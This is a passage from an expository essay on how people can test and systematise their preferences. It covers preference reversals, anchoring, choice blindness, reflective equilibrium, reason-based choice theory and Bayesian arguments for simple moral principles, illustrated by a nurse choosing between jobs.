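| Experiment | People | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
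|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary money | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary money | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real money | 14 | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, favourable bets | 44 | 81% | 10% |

Each percentage is a share of the cases in which that reversal was possible. The casino players also had to choose between and price bets that lose money on average, and there the pattern was the opposite. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher 76% of the time, presumably because they now started from the long shot's large possible loss when setting its price. So they weren't just asking high prices to keep playing, since that would have made these reversals less common.

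The economists David Grether and Charles Plott wanted to discredit the finding, at least as it applied to economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed 13 possible explanations, including confusion, weak incentives and the fact that the earlier experimenters were psychologists. Then they designed experiments to rule out as many as they could. When students chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher in 56% of cases without incentives and 70% with them.

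Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, tested whether the reversals came from people's choices or from their prices. They had each person choose between each bet and a sum of money that fell between the person's prices for the two bets. If you price a long shot at $6 but would rather have $5 than play it, you have priced it too high. Overpricing of this kind accounted for most of the reversals, and only about a tenth came from circular choices. People give the prize more weight when they answer in money, because the prize is also in money. So the nurse may give pay more weight when she asks herself what salary would persuade her than when she chooses between the jobs.

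### Prices and social security numbers

If the most someone will pay for a product reflects their preferences, an irrelevant number shouldn't change it. In Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, with a real chance of having to buy it.

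The 20% of students with the lowest digits would pay $16 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the 20% with the highest would pay $56. Students with higher digits would also pay more for every other product, though the effect was usually weaker. Although their prices depended on a number that had nothing to do with the products, more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

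The paper explains how prices like these can look orderly. Suppose a woman would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one, and her digits are 25. For whatever reason, she says yes to the ordinary wine at $25. To be consistent, she then has to value the rare wine at more than $25. Her later answers may fit together, but only because they follow from the first, which could easily have been different.

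Other experimenters have found much smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure with students in a laboratory, who generated the random number on a computer. Among 79 students naming selling prices, the correlations between numbers and prices ran from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study. Only a financial calculator showed a large effect, with high-number students asking nearly three times as much as low-number students. In a new group asked for buying prices, high-number students offered less for the calculator than low-number students did, so the first result may have been chance. Fudenberg and colleagues found no effect on prices for lotteries.

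The kind of number probably matters. When Chapman and Johnson used social security digits in an earlier experiment, about a third of the participants thought the digits were informative. It may be sensible to take a suggested price into account if you suspect the experimenter chose it for a reason. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review pooling the results of many experiments, found a large overall effect, but a smaller one, or none, when the numbers were random or people had money at stake. FORRT's *A field experiment to estimate the effects of anchoring and framing*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2025 attempt by Li and colleagues to repeat a study of what residents would pay for equipment to manage rainwater runoff. They estimated an effect of 3.4%, but their data were also compatible with no effect.

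The original study still has defenders. In another of its experiments, 132 people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Experimenters first asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. The 10-cent group then asked for 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group for 60. When a replication found a smaller gap, the research-methods blog Data Colada replied that people in the replication also responded less to the length of the noise, so the anchor's effect was about as large relative to the effect of length. It also argued that the original results were too strong statistically to come from selective reporting.

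Random numbers probably don't triple what most people would pay for ordinary goods, but a suggested price that looks meaningful can change the amount. The nurse will see many such figures, starting with the salaries in the job adverts. Her judgement of which of two things she prefers is more reliable than her judgement of how much either is worth to her, especially when one is plainly a better version of the other. Neither of her two jobs is plainly better, since each has some advantages over the other, as with Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets.

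### Defending a choice you didn't make

In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the other one. People noticed the swap in no more than about a quarter of cases. The rest of the time they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The psychologists called this choice blindness.

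The effect also occurs with tastes and moral opinions. Hall and colleagues (2010) had supermarket shoppers taste two jams, choose one, and taste it again while explaining their choice, but the second spoonful sometimes came from the other jar. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed some of the statements in a questionnaire on moral issues after people had rated them. When the participants read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of the view they had given a few minutes earlier.

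Someone who looks for principles should worry about this at least as much as someone who trusts the oracle. The man may really have preferred the first woman, and his choice may have reflected that accurately. But his explanation was wrong, and anyone who built a principle on it would conclude that he likes earrings.

A follow-up study is more worrying for the oracle method. Johansson and colleagues (2014) had people choose again between the same faces, and those who had accepted a swap became more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. Misleading people about their first choice changed the preference they later stated.

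### Finding a preference or making one

Plott later proposed that people do have consistent preferences but need practice to find them, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis (1996). In his account, people who are new to a task answer impulsively and attend to only part of it. With repetition, real consequences and feedback, their answers become stable and reflect what they want. If he is right, experiments in which people answer an unfamiliar question only once mostly measure inexperience.

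The rival view, which is close to Dai's, is that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever the question brings to mind. Slovic has defended this view, and *Coherent Arbitrariness* adds that the first answer then influences later ones.

Both views allow for inconsistent first answers, so a more useful test is what happens with practice. If people who start from different arbitrary numbers come to name similar prices, they are probably discovering a preference they already had. If each person becomes self-consistent but their prices stay as far apart as they began, they have probably built their preferences from those arbitrary numbers. In the noise experiment, everyone heard a sample first and then went through nine rounds of pricing, and Ariely and colleagues concluded that experience did not reduce the effect of the first number. That favours the view that preferences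 are constructed, at least for an odd experience with no market price.

The evidence on preference reversals supports Plott better. Collins and James (2015) note that reversals persisted through all of Grether and Plott's variations, but that later work made them less common. In one such study, *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people price the bets in repeated auctions. At first people showed the usual reversals, but by the fifth round their bids mostly agreed with their choices, and neither kind of reversal was more common than the other.

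Even this has another explanation. Bidders in a repeated auction see the market price after each round, and they may move towards it because they aren't sure of their own value. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) called this the shaping hypothesis and found evidence for it in auctions for lotteries. So when bids converge, people may have discovered their preferences or just copied one another. To tell which, you would let people practise privately, seeing only the consequences of their own decisions, and then change the way you ask. Someone who has found a preference should give the same ranking in the new format, while someone who has only memorised a price has no particular reason to.

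The two views may be right about different things, since people get far more practice with food than with jobs. Even if Plott is right that the nurse has preferences between jobs to discover, she won't work in enough hospitals to discover them by his method.

### Questions that nobody has asked you before

A person has only a few of her preferences in mind at any one time. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Stuart Armstrong describes the rest as accessible but not accessed. He borrows Wei Dai's comparison to a translator, who knows a great deal about a language but can't list most of it, and needs actual sentences to bring the knowledge out. In the same way, a question can bring to mind a preference that someone wasn't thinking about.

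Armstrong defines a hypothetical as a short event, such as a friend's question or something on television, that makes a person picture a situation and pass judgement on it. If J(A, B) is positive, she thinks A is better than B, and a larger number means a stronger preference. Swapping the two situations only changes the sign:

J(B, A) = −J(A, B).

She doesn't have to say anything aloud, because her judgement is what counts. Armstrong then imagines all the short events that could happen to her in, say, a week, each as if it were the first that week, and collects the judgements she would make. This condition is meant to change her as little as possible while finding out what she thinks. Only one question can actually come first, so in practice somebody would have to estimate the answers.

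The questions become one-step hypotheticals when they raise something she has never considered. For example, if explorers discovered a living tribe of Neanderthals, should they have human rights? Armstrong asks only what she would think on first meeting the problem, not what she would think if she were wiser or had thought about it for years.

A reader, Avturchin, objected that such a question might force a choice instead of revealing a preference. The person asked might answer the Neanderthal question at random and then defend her answer to stay consistent. Armstrong replied that the later defence doesn't matter, because the method considers each question separately and doesn't follow up on her answer. He said the question does "a bit of both", revealing a preference and forcing a choice. New questions should produce more contradictions than familiar ones, but the contradictions shouldn't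 be random, and their pattern is informative.

This seems right, but it changes what we can claim to have found. If the nurse would say yes to Neanderthal rights however the question was put, then something in her favoured that answer before she was asked, and calling it a preference does little harm. But suppose she would say yes after seeing a photograph of a Neanderthal child and no after reading about their skulls. She was already disposed to react to the photograph in one way and to the skulls in another, but she had no view on Neanderthal rights as such. If she now adopts one, the question has helped to create it.

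Another commenter pointed out that someone may prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow, which breaks the rule about signs. Armstrong answered that the preference is conditional. Perhaps the person likes a change from whatever they ate the day before. But we can make any record of answers consistent by adding enough conditions, so a condition is informative only if it also predicts what they will pick on the third day.

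### Checking your own answers

The nurse can use methods from some of these experiments. She should write each answer down, since people are bad at noticing when somebody presents a different answer as theirs, and she shouldn't look at her notes before she answers the same question again.

| Check | What she could do | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again later | Choose once after a day off and once after a hard shift | The offers are nearly tied, or her preference depends on her mood |
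| Reword the question | Ask which job she would accept, then which she would turn down | Each wording makes her look for different things |
| Reverse the order | Read the clinic's offer first, then start with the hospital's | She judges the second offer by comparison with the first |
| Change the response format | Choose between the jobs, then name the salary that would make them equal | Pay gets more weight when she answers in pounds |

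She can also rate each job out of ten on separate days and then compare them side by side. *Coherent Arbitrariness* describes a study in which people judged two politicians. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. When each person saw only one politician, the first was rated more favourably, presumably because people couldn't tell whether 1,000 jobs was a lot. People who saw both preferred the second. If the nurse's separate ratings disagree with her comparison, she should look for a feature that she finds hard to judge on its own, such as the number of patients per nurse.

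One changed answer doesn't prove much. Suppose she has a real leaning towards the clinic and would choose it nine times out of ten. If her answers are independent, two of them will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If she would choose it only six times out of ten, they will disagree 48% of the time. She would need to ask herself several times to tell these cases apart. A repeated answer doesn't prove much either if she remembers the first one and wants to be consistent. Changing the format helps, because she can't repeat "the clinic" when she has to answer with a salary.

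When a check fails, at least one of her answers depends on something besides the two jobs, so she can't treat all of them as final. She can usually tell where to look for the cause, because she knows what she changed between answers. But the failure doesn't show which answer to drop, or that she has no preference.

Answers that vary can still settle a decision. Suppose the hospital pays £7,000 a year more than the clinic, and the nurse asks herself in several ways how much more than the clinic it would have to pay before she would take the job. She gets £9,000, £12,000 and £10,000. She can't put an exact price on the difference, but all three answers are above £7,000, so she prefers the clinic. If her answers run from £5,000 to £9,000 instead, asking again probably won't settle it. She would do better to find out what she considered when she said £5,000 but forgot when she said £9,000.

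## Looking for the principles behind the answers

The usual procedure for getting from verdicts to principles comes from a puzzle about logic. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked how we justify a rule of inference. He answered that we justify a rule by showing that it fits the inferences we accept, and an inference by showing that it follows the rules. This is circular, but Goodman thought the circle was harmless, because we change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we won't give up.

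John Rawls used the same procedure for moral judgements, and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he called its end point reflective equilibrium. We can break it into five steps.

1. Collect considered verdicts, leaving out any that you gave while upset, frightened or unsure.
2. Propose a principle that would produce those verdicts.
3. Work out what the principle implies for cases you haven't judged yet.
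4. Judge those cases and compare.
5. Where the two disagree, change the principle or the verdict, and start again from step 3.

Rawls also left out judgements by people who stand to gain from the answer. That makes sense for questions of justice but not for the nurse, because she stands to gain or lose from whichever job she picks. She can still leave out judgements she made at the end of a bad night shift.

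Rawls compared the search for principles to writing a grammar. Native speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is well formed, but describing that ability takes rules that most of them have never heard of. If preferences are like this, the nurse can't find her principles just by asking herself what they are. She has to guess at them and test the guesses against her judgments.

### Ten verdicts and one price

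Suppose five hospitals offer her jobs that differ, as far as she knows, only in pay and commute. She decides which job she prefers in each of the ten possible pairs. She then tries out the principle that avoiding an hour of daily commuting is worth £6,000 a year to her.

| Offer | Pay | Daily commute | Pay minus £6,000 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £47,000 | 90 minutes | £38,000 |
| B | £43,000 | 60 minutes | £37,000 |
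| C | £39,000 | 30 minutes | £36,000 |
| D | £41,000 | 60 minutes | £35,000 |
| E | £46,000 | 120 minutes | £34,000 |

In nine of the ten pairs, she prefers the offer with the higher figure in the last column. The exception is the pair A and B, where she prefers B.

No price per hour reproduces all ten of her verdicts. She chooses B over A, giving up £4,000 to save half an hour, so an hour must be worth more than £8,000 to her. But she also prefers A to C, refusing to give up £8,000 to save an hour. Any price between £5,000 and £8,000 reproduces every verdict except B over A. A utility function can still fit her answers, because they contain no cycles and rank the offers B, A, C, D, E.

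She could also write down her ten verdicts and call the list her principle. It would have no exceptions. But if a sixth hospital offers £42,000 and a 30-minute commute, the list gives her no answer, while the price rule puts the new offer at £39,000, above all the others. It comes out on top at any price between £5,000 and £8,000, so if she looks at the offer and would rather have A, she has learned that something is wrong with the rule. (Whether a short rule is also more likely to be *right* than a long list is a harder question.)

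The misfit between A and B may be a slip. If she gives the wrong answer one time in twenty, the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Slips are most likely between offers that are nearly tied, and by her rule A and B are only £1,000 apart. She can check by asking herself the question in another form, such as what salary would make A exactly as good as B.

If she keeps preferring B, the rule may leave out a feature that matters. Perhaps any commute over an hour makes her miss supper with her son, and she would pay £1,500 a year to avoid that. This lowers A to £36,500, between B and C, and now all ten verdicts fit. But she has added a number to the rule to explain one verdict, which is easy to do. The supper explanation is worth keeping only if it also predicts her verdicts in new cases. It implies that she would prefer A to B if A let her start half an hour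 earlier, and that she would mark down a job with a late finish even if the commute were short.

Or she may have found a real exception. Suppose A is the hospital where her father died, and she doesn't want to work there. Her reason doesn't apply to any other job, so she can keep the price rule for the rest.

To tell a missing feature from an exception, she can imagine a different hospital with A's pay, hours and commute. If she still prefers B, the cause is the pay or the commute, or something that follows from them, such as the missed supper. If she now prefers the other hospital, she has something against A itself. If none of these explanations holds up, her principle and her verdict conflict, and she has to decide which to revise.

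### Features and weights

The price rule specifies which features matter and how to weigh them against each other. In the example of the four cakes, the eater could start considering different features without changing how they weigh them. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) generalizes this idea.

Let M be the set of features that move a person at a given moment. In their theory, she prefers x to y when the features in M that x has outrank the features in M that y has. They call the ranking of combinations of features her weighing relation. In the simplest case each feature R has a weight w(R), and an option's score is the sum of the weights of those features in M that it has:

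score(x) = Σ w(R), over every R in M that is true of x.

In their example, a person choosing between health care schemes gives a weight of 2 to "everyone can get it" and 1 to "it is cheap for me".

| Scheme | Both features move her | Only access moves her | Only her own costs move her |
|---|---|---|---|
| For everyone, cheap for her | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| For everyone, expensive for her | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Not for everyone, cheap for her | 1 | 0 | 1 |
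| Not for everyone, expensive for her | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When she thinks only about her own bills, she prefers the third scheme to the second. If a friend's illness makes her think about access as well, her preference reverses. She needn't have learned any new facts, so the standard theory can't explain the change. Under that theory, two people who still disagree after sharing their information also have nothing left to discuss. If Dietrich and List are right, people who disagree can still find out whether they are considering different features or weighing the same ones differently.

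Dietrich and List prove that, provided the sets of features that can move a person overlap in a suitable way, a single weighing relation fits her preferences in every state of mind if and only if those preferences meet two conditions. The first is that she is indifferent between options that have the same features in M. The second is that when a new feature starts to move her, it doesn't change her ranking of two options that both lack it.

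The second condition seems to have counterexamples. A man prefers McDonald's to a vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. Once he starts to care about having Bordeaux with dinner, he prefers the vegan restaurant, although neither place has wine. Dietrich and List reply that he must also have started to care about sophisticated food. That is plausible, but if we can always add an unmentioned feature, nothing could count against the theory. Dietrich and List answer that the theory becomes testable once someone adds a definite assumption. For example, if at most three yes-or-no features can affect a person's preferences at once, she has only 2³ = 8 combinations to rank, so she can't rank nine options without a tie.

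We still need a way to tell which features are moving her. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who prefers coffee to tea, where the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. "She likes red cups" predicts her choice just as well as "she likes the taste of coffee". If we say that only the features that are her reasons count, we can't use the theory to explain what a reason is. In practice we can swap the cups, which is the same test as moving A's pay and hours to another hospital.

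Schwarz also points out that many of the reasons people give don't belong on a list of what they value. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but you value staying dry. If the nurse writes "near the bus stop" on her list of what matters, she will have to rewrite the list when she buys a car.

Another test is to imagine that the reason no longer applies and ask whether you would still want the same thing. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, compares two people. One speaks carefully at work because her boss fires anyone who doesn't. If she learned that her speech made no difference to her job, she would happily stop. The other has become more honest with his friends and has noticed that they help him more. He would still want to be honest even if he could get the same help by magic without opening up to them, because he thinks honesty is part of a good friendship,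 so the help was never his full reason. Suppose the nurse says that she wants difficult cases because they lead to promotion. She can ask whether she would still want them if she were certain of the promotion anyway.

Edelman also argues that people's values show in what they look for, before they choose anything. A man who wants to be witty spends the whole conversation searching for jokes, and that search reveals much more about him than the joke he finally tells. The nurse's ten verdicts are all about hospital jobs within an hour of her home. Her reasons for not looking at anything else may matter more to her than the price of commuting, but she can't discover them by fitting a rule to those verdicts.

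### How simple the principles are

In "Thou Art Godshatter" (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that we should not expect human values to reduce to a short rule. Natural selection favours only leaving more copies of one's genes, but no early animal could have understood that goal or worked out how to achieve it. Instead, our ancestors inherited many separate desires, such as those for sweet food, sex, friends and the approval of others, each of which happened to help them reproduce where they lived. We still want these things for their own sake, which is why people who understand evolution use contraception. On this view, the desires have no reason to share a theme, because what they had in common was their effect on reproduction, which most people don't value as such.

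Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, reach a similar conclusion by imagining a genie who will enforce any moral principle you give it, literally and everywhere, for ever. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one delightful experience. If you tell it to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. Few people want either result, so few value only pleasure or only the absence of suffering. The argument works against each principle tried so far, but it can't show that every short principle would fail. A principle with two or three parts might do much better than one with a single part.

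The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, has a different objection. He thinks we can't give features fixed weights, however many we list, because a feature that counts in favour of one option can count against another, or not count at all. If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to give it back. But if I find out that you stole it from the library, Dancy thinks I have no reason to return it to you, not just a weaker one. A generalist can answer that the real reason was always that I borrowed the book from its owner, and that the weight of this reason never changes. Dancy expects this longer description to have exceptions too.

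In Dietrich and List's terms, the dispute is about whether a person's weighing relation is separable. If it is, adding the same feature to two options never changes which of them she prefers. The nurse's weighing relation is probably not separable, because difficult cases attract her to a ward where a senior nurse is on hand but put her off a ward where she would be alone at night.

How common this is matters a good deal. With ten yes-or-no features, a separable rule that adds up weights needs only 10 numbers. If every pair of features can also affect each other, it needs 45 more. If each combination needs its own place in the ranking, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 places to fill, and the nurse again has something like a list of verdicts. But one exception about difficult cases brings her only to 11 numbers, which gives particularism little support.

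There is some evidence that adding up works quite well. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes experiments in which people chose between imaginary cars and rated how important each feature was to them. Most chose the car with the highest total by their own ratings, whether they thought hard, chose immediately or did another task first. But the experimenters had described each car as a list of separate features, the format that makes adding up easiest, and people don't encounter jobs or friends as lists.

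Consistent verdicts can hide inconsistent weights. Dietrich and List describe someone choosing between three cars, each of which has exactly two of the features fast, big and green. When she cares about all three features, she is indifferent between the cars. But when she cares about only two at a time, her choices imply that fast beats big, big beats green, and green beats fast. She couldn't keep this circular ranking if she also had to rank a car that was only fast, one that was only big and one that was only green while caring about all three features, but no such cars are for sale. The nurse, however, can imagine jobs that have only one attraction each.

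### A few goals and a lifetime of learning

Complicated preferences might still come from something simple, and Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* gives a toy model of how this could happen. A person in this model has an unconscious part that wants only health, sex, status and power, and a conscious part that makes all the decisions. The unconscious part can influence those decisions only by rewarding or punishing the conscious part with pleasure and pain, or by giving it new things to want. So it might make someone fall in love with number theory because that is her best route to status. Years later, when politics looks more promising, she suddenly feels that abstract mathematics is a waste of time, though she sincerely believes that she never cared about status.

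Dai notes that Yudkowsky's argument explains why human values aren't simple, but not why one person loves model trains and another astronomy, or why people lose interest in things for no apparent reason. The model explains both with four goals. One reader objected that far too few people have gained status from mathematics for status to explain why so many have devoted themselves to it. The reader thought it more likely that humans tend to become absorbed in whatever their society encourages, because our ancestors had to learn very different skills in different places. But this explanation, like the model, is a short rule that could produce almost any hobby.

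So the two sides may be closer than they look. The rule "repeat whatever earned you praise" is short, but to derive one woman's tastes from it, you would need to know who had praised her, and for what, since she was two. Without that record, her tastes are about as hard to summarise as if evolution had supplied each one separately. *How Not to be Stupid* warns that any simple rule will get your preferences wrong, and this could be good advice even if a simple mechanism produced them all.

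The model also shows why finding the generating principle doesn't settle what somebody values. Dai asks whose preferences we should count. If we treat the number theorist as a single agent, her true goals are health, sex, status and power, and mathematics is only a means. If we count only what she consciously wants, the answer depends on the year we ask. Dai also mentions a compromise between the two parts, but doesn't see what would justify it.

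Muehlhauser hoped that neuroscience could help with this choice. *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* draws on a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, according to which at least three systems in the brain assign values to our options.

- The model-based system predicts what each action would lead to and picks the one with the best result.
- The model-free system repeats whatever worked before. A rat that has learned to press a lever for cheese will go on pressing it after someone poisons the cheese, because this system stores the value of pressing and keeps no record of what the pressing was for.
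- The Pavlovian system moves us towards pleasant things and away from unpleasant ones. If an experimenter arranges things so that food retreats when an animal approaches and comes nearer when it backs away, the animal still can't help approaching.

The three systems can conflict, which might explain why people's choices are inconsistent. Only the first has anything like a utility function. Muehlhauser suggested that, on reflection, we might accept that system's values as our own and dismiss the other two as crude shortcuts.

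This may be too tidy even as a description. One reader doubted that the systems separate cleanly, since most plans include steps like "I don't know why this works, but it worked last time". Even if the description is right, the conclusion is open to doubt. Yudkowsky distrusted it because it was so convenient, and imagined someone jumping up afterwards to announce that love and friendship had been in the other two systems all along. Another reader asked where the model-based system gets its goals. If it learns them from what the Pavlovian system registers as pleasant, discarding the Pavlovian system would discard the source of the values we meant to keep.

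Muehlhauser's argument also needs the claim that we would endorse the first system on reflection, and a brain scan can't supply that.

The distinction is useful for the smaller purpose of deciding whether to discount a particular feeling. Suppose the nurse is drawn to one hospital because she was happy there ten years ago. If she learns that everyone she liked has left and still feels just as drawn to it, she is behaving like the rat with the poisoned cheese. She can discount the feeling by her own standards, because she wanted the company of people who are no longer there.

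### When giving reasons makes things worse

So far the nurse has mostly inferred her principles from her judgments. Asking herself why she likes each job would be quicker, but in some experiments this did harm.

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated topic. The ratings of students who gave no reasons had a correlation of 0.55 with trained tasters' rankings, compared with only 0.11 for those who gave reasons. In a second study, students who analysed their reasons made university course choices that agreed less well with the opinions of people who had taken the courses.

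The MIT Press Reader points out a weakness in the jam study. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have been describing jams they could hardly remember. Five students in an early version gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to prove much.

It is also unclear why anyone should like the jam that experts like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, avoided this problem by asking people later whether they were happy with their own choice. They showed 43 women five posters, a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. All 43 then rated the posters and picked one to take home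 while no one was watching.

Twenty of the 21 women who gave no reasons took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who gave reasons. About three and a half weeks later, a researcher phoned the women to ask whether they had hung the poster up, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. On a scale where zero is the average, the women who had given reasons scored −0.26 for satisfaction and the others scored 0.26.

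Wilson and colleagues think that the women wrote down whatever was easiest to put into words, and a humorous poster, such as a cat with a caption, gives people plenty to say. On average, they listed 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, although almost none of the women who weren't asked for reasons chose one. Their ratings then matched what they had written, with an average correlation of 0.93. Over the following weeks they forgot their reasons and their usual taste returned, leaving those who had chosen a humorous poster with one that didn't suit them.

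This explanation fits most but not all of the results. If the harm came from picking the wrong poster, women who gave reasons and still took an art poster should have been as happy with it as women who took one without giving reasons. But they averaged −0.10, compared with 0.23. With 14 and 19 women in these groups, the gap could be chance. It could also mean that explaining a choice makes people less happy with it in some other way.

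Giving reasons seemed to do the most damage among women who had taken few art courses. In that group, those who gave reasons averaged −0.54, against 0.21 for those who didn't. Among women with more training, the scores were −0.02 and 0.14. Someone who knows a subject has better words for it, and her reasons are more likely to agree with each other. The kind of thing being judged matters too. Wilson and colleagues expect no trouble with can openers, because there are few plausible reasons to like one and those reasons are probably the true ones. The researchers also haven't found the same effect when people concentrate on how they feel without trying to explain it.

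This doesn't mean the nurse should stop thinking and let her unconscious decide. In an experiment with almost 400 participants, about 60% picked the best option whether they had thought about the choice or been distracted, contrary to some psychologists' claim that people choose better after a few minutes of distraction.

Someone looking for the principles behind her preferences should give her verdicts first and look for reasons afterwards. If she lists reasons first, her verdicts may follow the list, and any principle she draws from the list will then seem to fit them. To guard against this, she can set aside a few earlier verdicts, work out a principle from the rest and check whether it predicts the ones she set aside. She should also be suspicious if a preference changes as soon as she has explained it, and more so if it has changed back a few weeks later.

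Another warning sign is a lopsided list. Salary, training and rare cases are easy to write down, so the hospital may get a dozen entries while the clinic gets only one, that she felt at ease there. If she then counts the entries, she will mostly be measuring how easy each job is to describe.

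## Why prefer a simple principle if there is no fact to discover

The nurse's price rule matches nine of her ten verdicts about the five hospitals, while a list of the verdicts matches all ten. If she changes the tenth verdict to fit the rule, she needs a reason to trust the rule over that verdict. A scientist could answer that a simple theory is often closer to the truth than a complicated one that fits every measurement. But if there is no truth about what is worth wanting, it is unclear what simplicity could be evidence of.

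Zhao raises this problem for moral philosophy. Many philosophers will give up a good many ordinary moral judgements to get a theory that is consistent, simple and deep. A deep theory has principles general enough to explain why particular acts are right or wrong. Zhao calls this radical moral theorizing and argues that only realists can give the most natural reason for doing it. He counts a view as realist if it holds that there are moral truths in a demanding sense, even if those truths depend on human minds. His anti-realists include error theorists, who think no moral claims are true, and non-cognitivists, who think moral claims express attitudes like disapproval and don't describe anything.

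### When a simple theory is more likely to be true

Suppose two students hand in the same essay, word for word. They probably wrote it together, because two people working separately would almost never produce identical essays. The philosopher Elliott Sober uses this kind of reasoning, which goes back to Hans Reichenbach, to explain why scientists prefer one common cause to several separate ones. Zhao applies it to morality. We think many acts are wrong, such as injuring people, breaking promises, and repaying kindness with nothing. A pluralist explains this by several separate duties with nothing deeper in common. A unitary theory holds that all these acts are wrong because they share one feature, such as causing suffering.

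Take ten kinds of act, each of which is either wrong or permissible. That allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of moral facts. If pluralism makes them all equally likely, the pattern we actually find had a chance of 1 in 1,024. Now suppose there are 20 features that might make acts wrong. Each feature fixes one pattern, and one of the 20 patterns is the right one, so on the unitary theory the chance was 1 in 20. Bayes' rule tells us to multiply our earlier odds by the ratio of these chances:

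(1/20) ÷ (1/1,024) = 51.2.

Someone who thought the two theories equally likely beforehand should now favour the unitary theory by about 51 to 1.

So far we have assumed that we know the moral facts. In practice we have only our judgements, and some may be wrong. Suppose each judgement has a chance e of being wrong, independently of the others, and the best single principle disagrees with one of our ten. If that principle is true, we made exactly one mistake, in that place, and the chance of this is e(1 − e)⁹. Pluralism still gives our judgements a chance of 1 in 1,024, because if all patterns of facts are equally likely, so are all patterns of judgements. The odds for the unitary theory are then

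(1,024/20) × e(1 − e)⁹,

leaving out the other 19 features, which we can suppose fit much worse.

| Judgements the single principle misses | Odds if judgements err 1% of the time | Odds if they err 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| One | 0.47 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Two | 0.005 to 1 | 0.22 to 1 |

If our judgements are wrong only 1% of the time, one conflict between them and the single principle is enough to favour pluralism. If they are wrong 10% of the time, we should still favour the single principle after one conflict and conclude that we probably misjudged that case. Two conflicts count heavily against the single principle at either error rate.

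Zhao thinks this explains why realists disagree about theory. W. D. Ross thought our basic duties were as self-evident as mathematical axioms, and left them as a list. Michael Huemer suspects that many moral intuitions come from bias, and is more willing to reject them. But distrusting our intuitions helps the simple theory only up to a point. If our judgements were no better than coin tosses, they would not be evidence for any theory, and the odds would return to their starting values.

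The figures also questionably assume that, on a pluralist theory, injuring people is as likely to be permissible as wrong, which Ross would hardly accept. If pluralism gave each of the ten judgements a 90% chance, the chance of all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The unitary theory's chance is 5%, so the judgements would favour pluralism by 7 to 1. We also have to list the 20 features before looking at the judgements, because afterwards anyone can find a feature that fits, such as "is one of these ten acts". Even with Zhao's assumptions and a perfect fit, someone who began by thinking pluralism 100 times more likely would still favour it by about 2 to 1.

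Whatever numbers we choose, the calculation assumes there is something our judgements can be right or wrong about, so a non-cognitivist has no number to put in for e.

The nurse can still use the argument to explain her verdicts, because there is a fact about what produces them even if there is none about which job is worth wanting. A simple principle that explains her verdicts has the same advantage as a simple theory of why two essays match. If she has other evidence that she makes slips, for instance, she can conclude that preferring B to A was probably one. But she learns only how her preferences work, and if the verdict wasn't a slip, simplicity gives her no reason to change it.

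### Getting the argument without the facts

Quasi-realists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard are non-cognitivists who hold that "it is true that theft is wrong" adds nothing to "theft is wrong". This lets them talk about moral truth while still thinking that moral claims express attitudes. They could restate the Bayesian argument as the claim that we should be more confident that injury, promise-breaking and the rest are all wrong if we assume a single principle than if we assume many separate duties.

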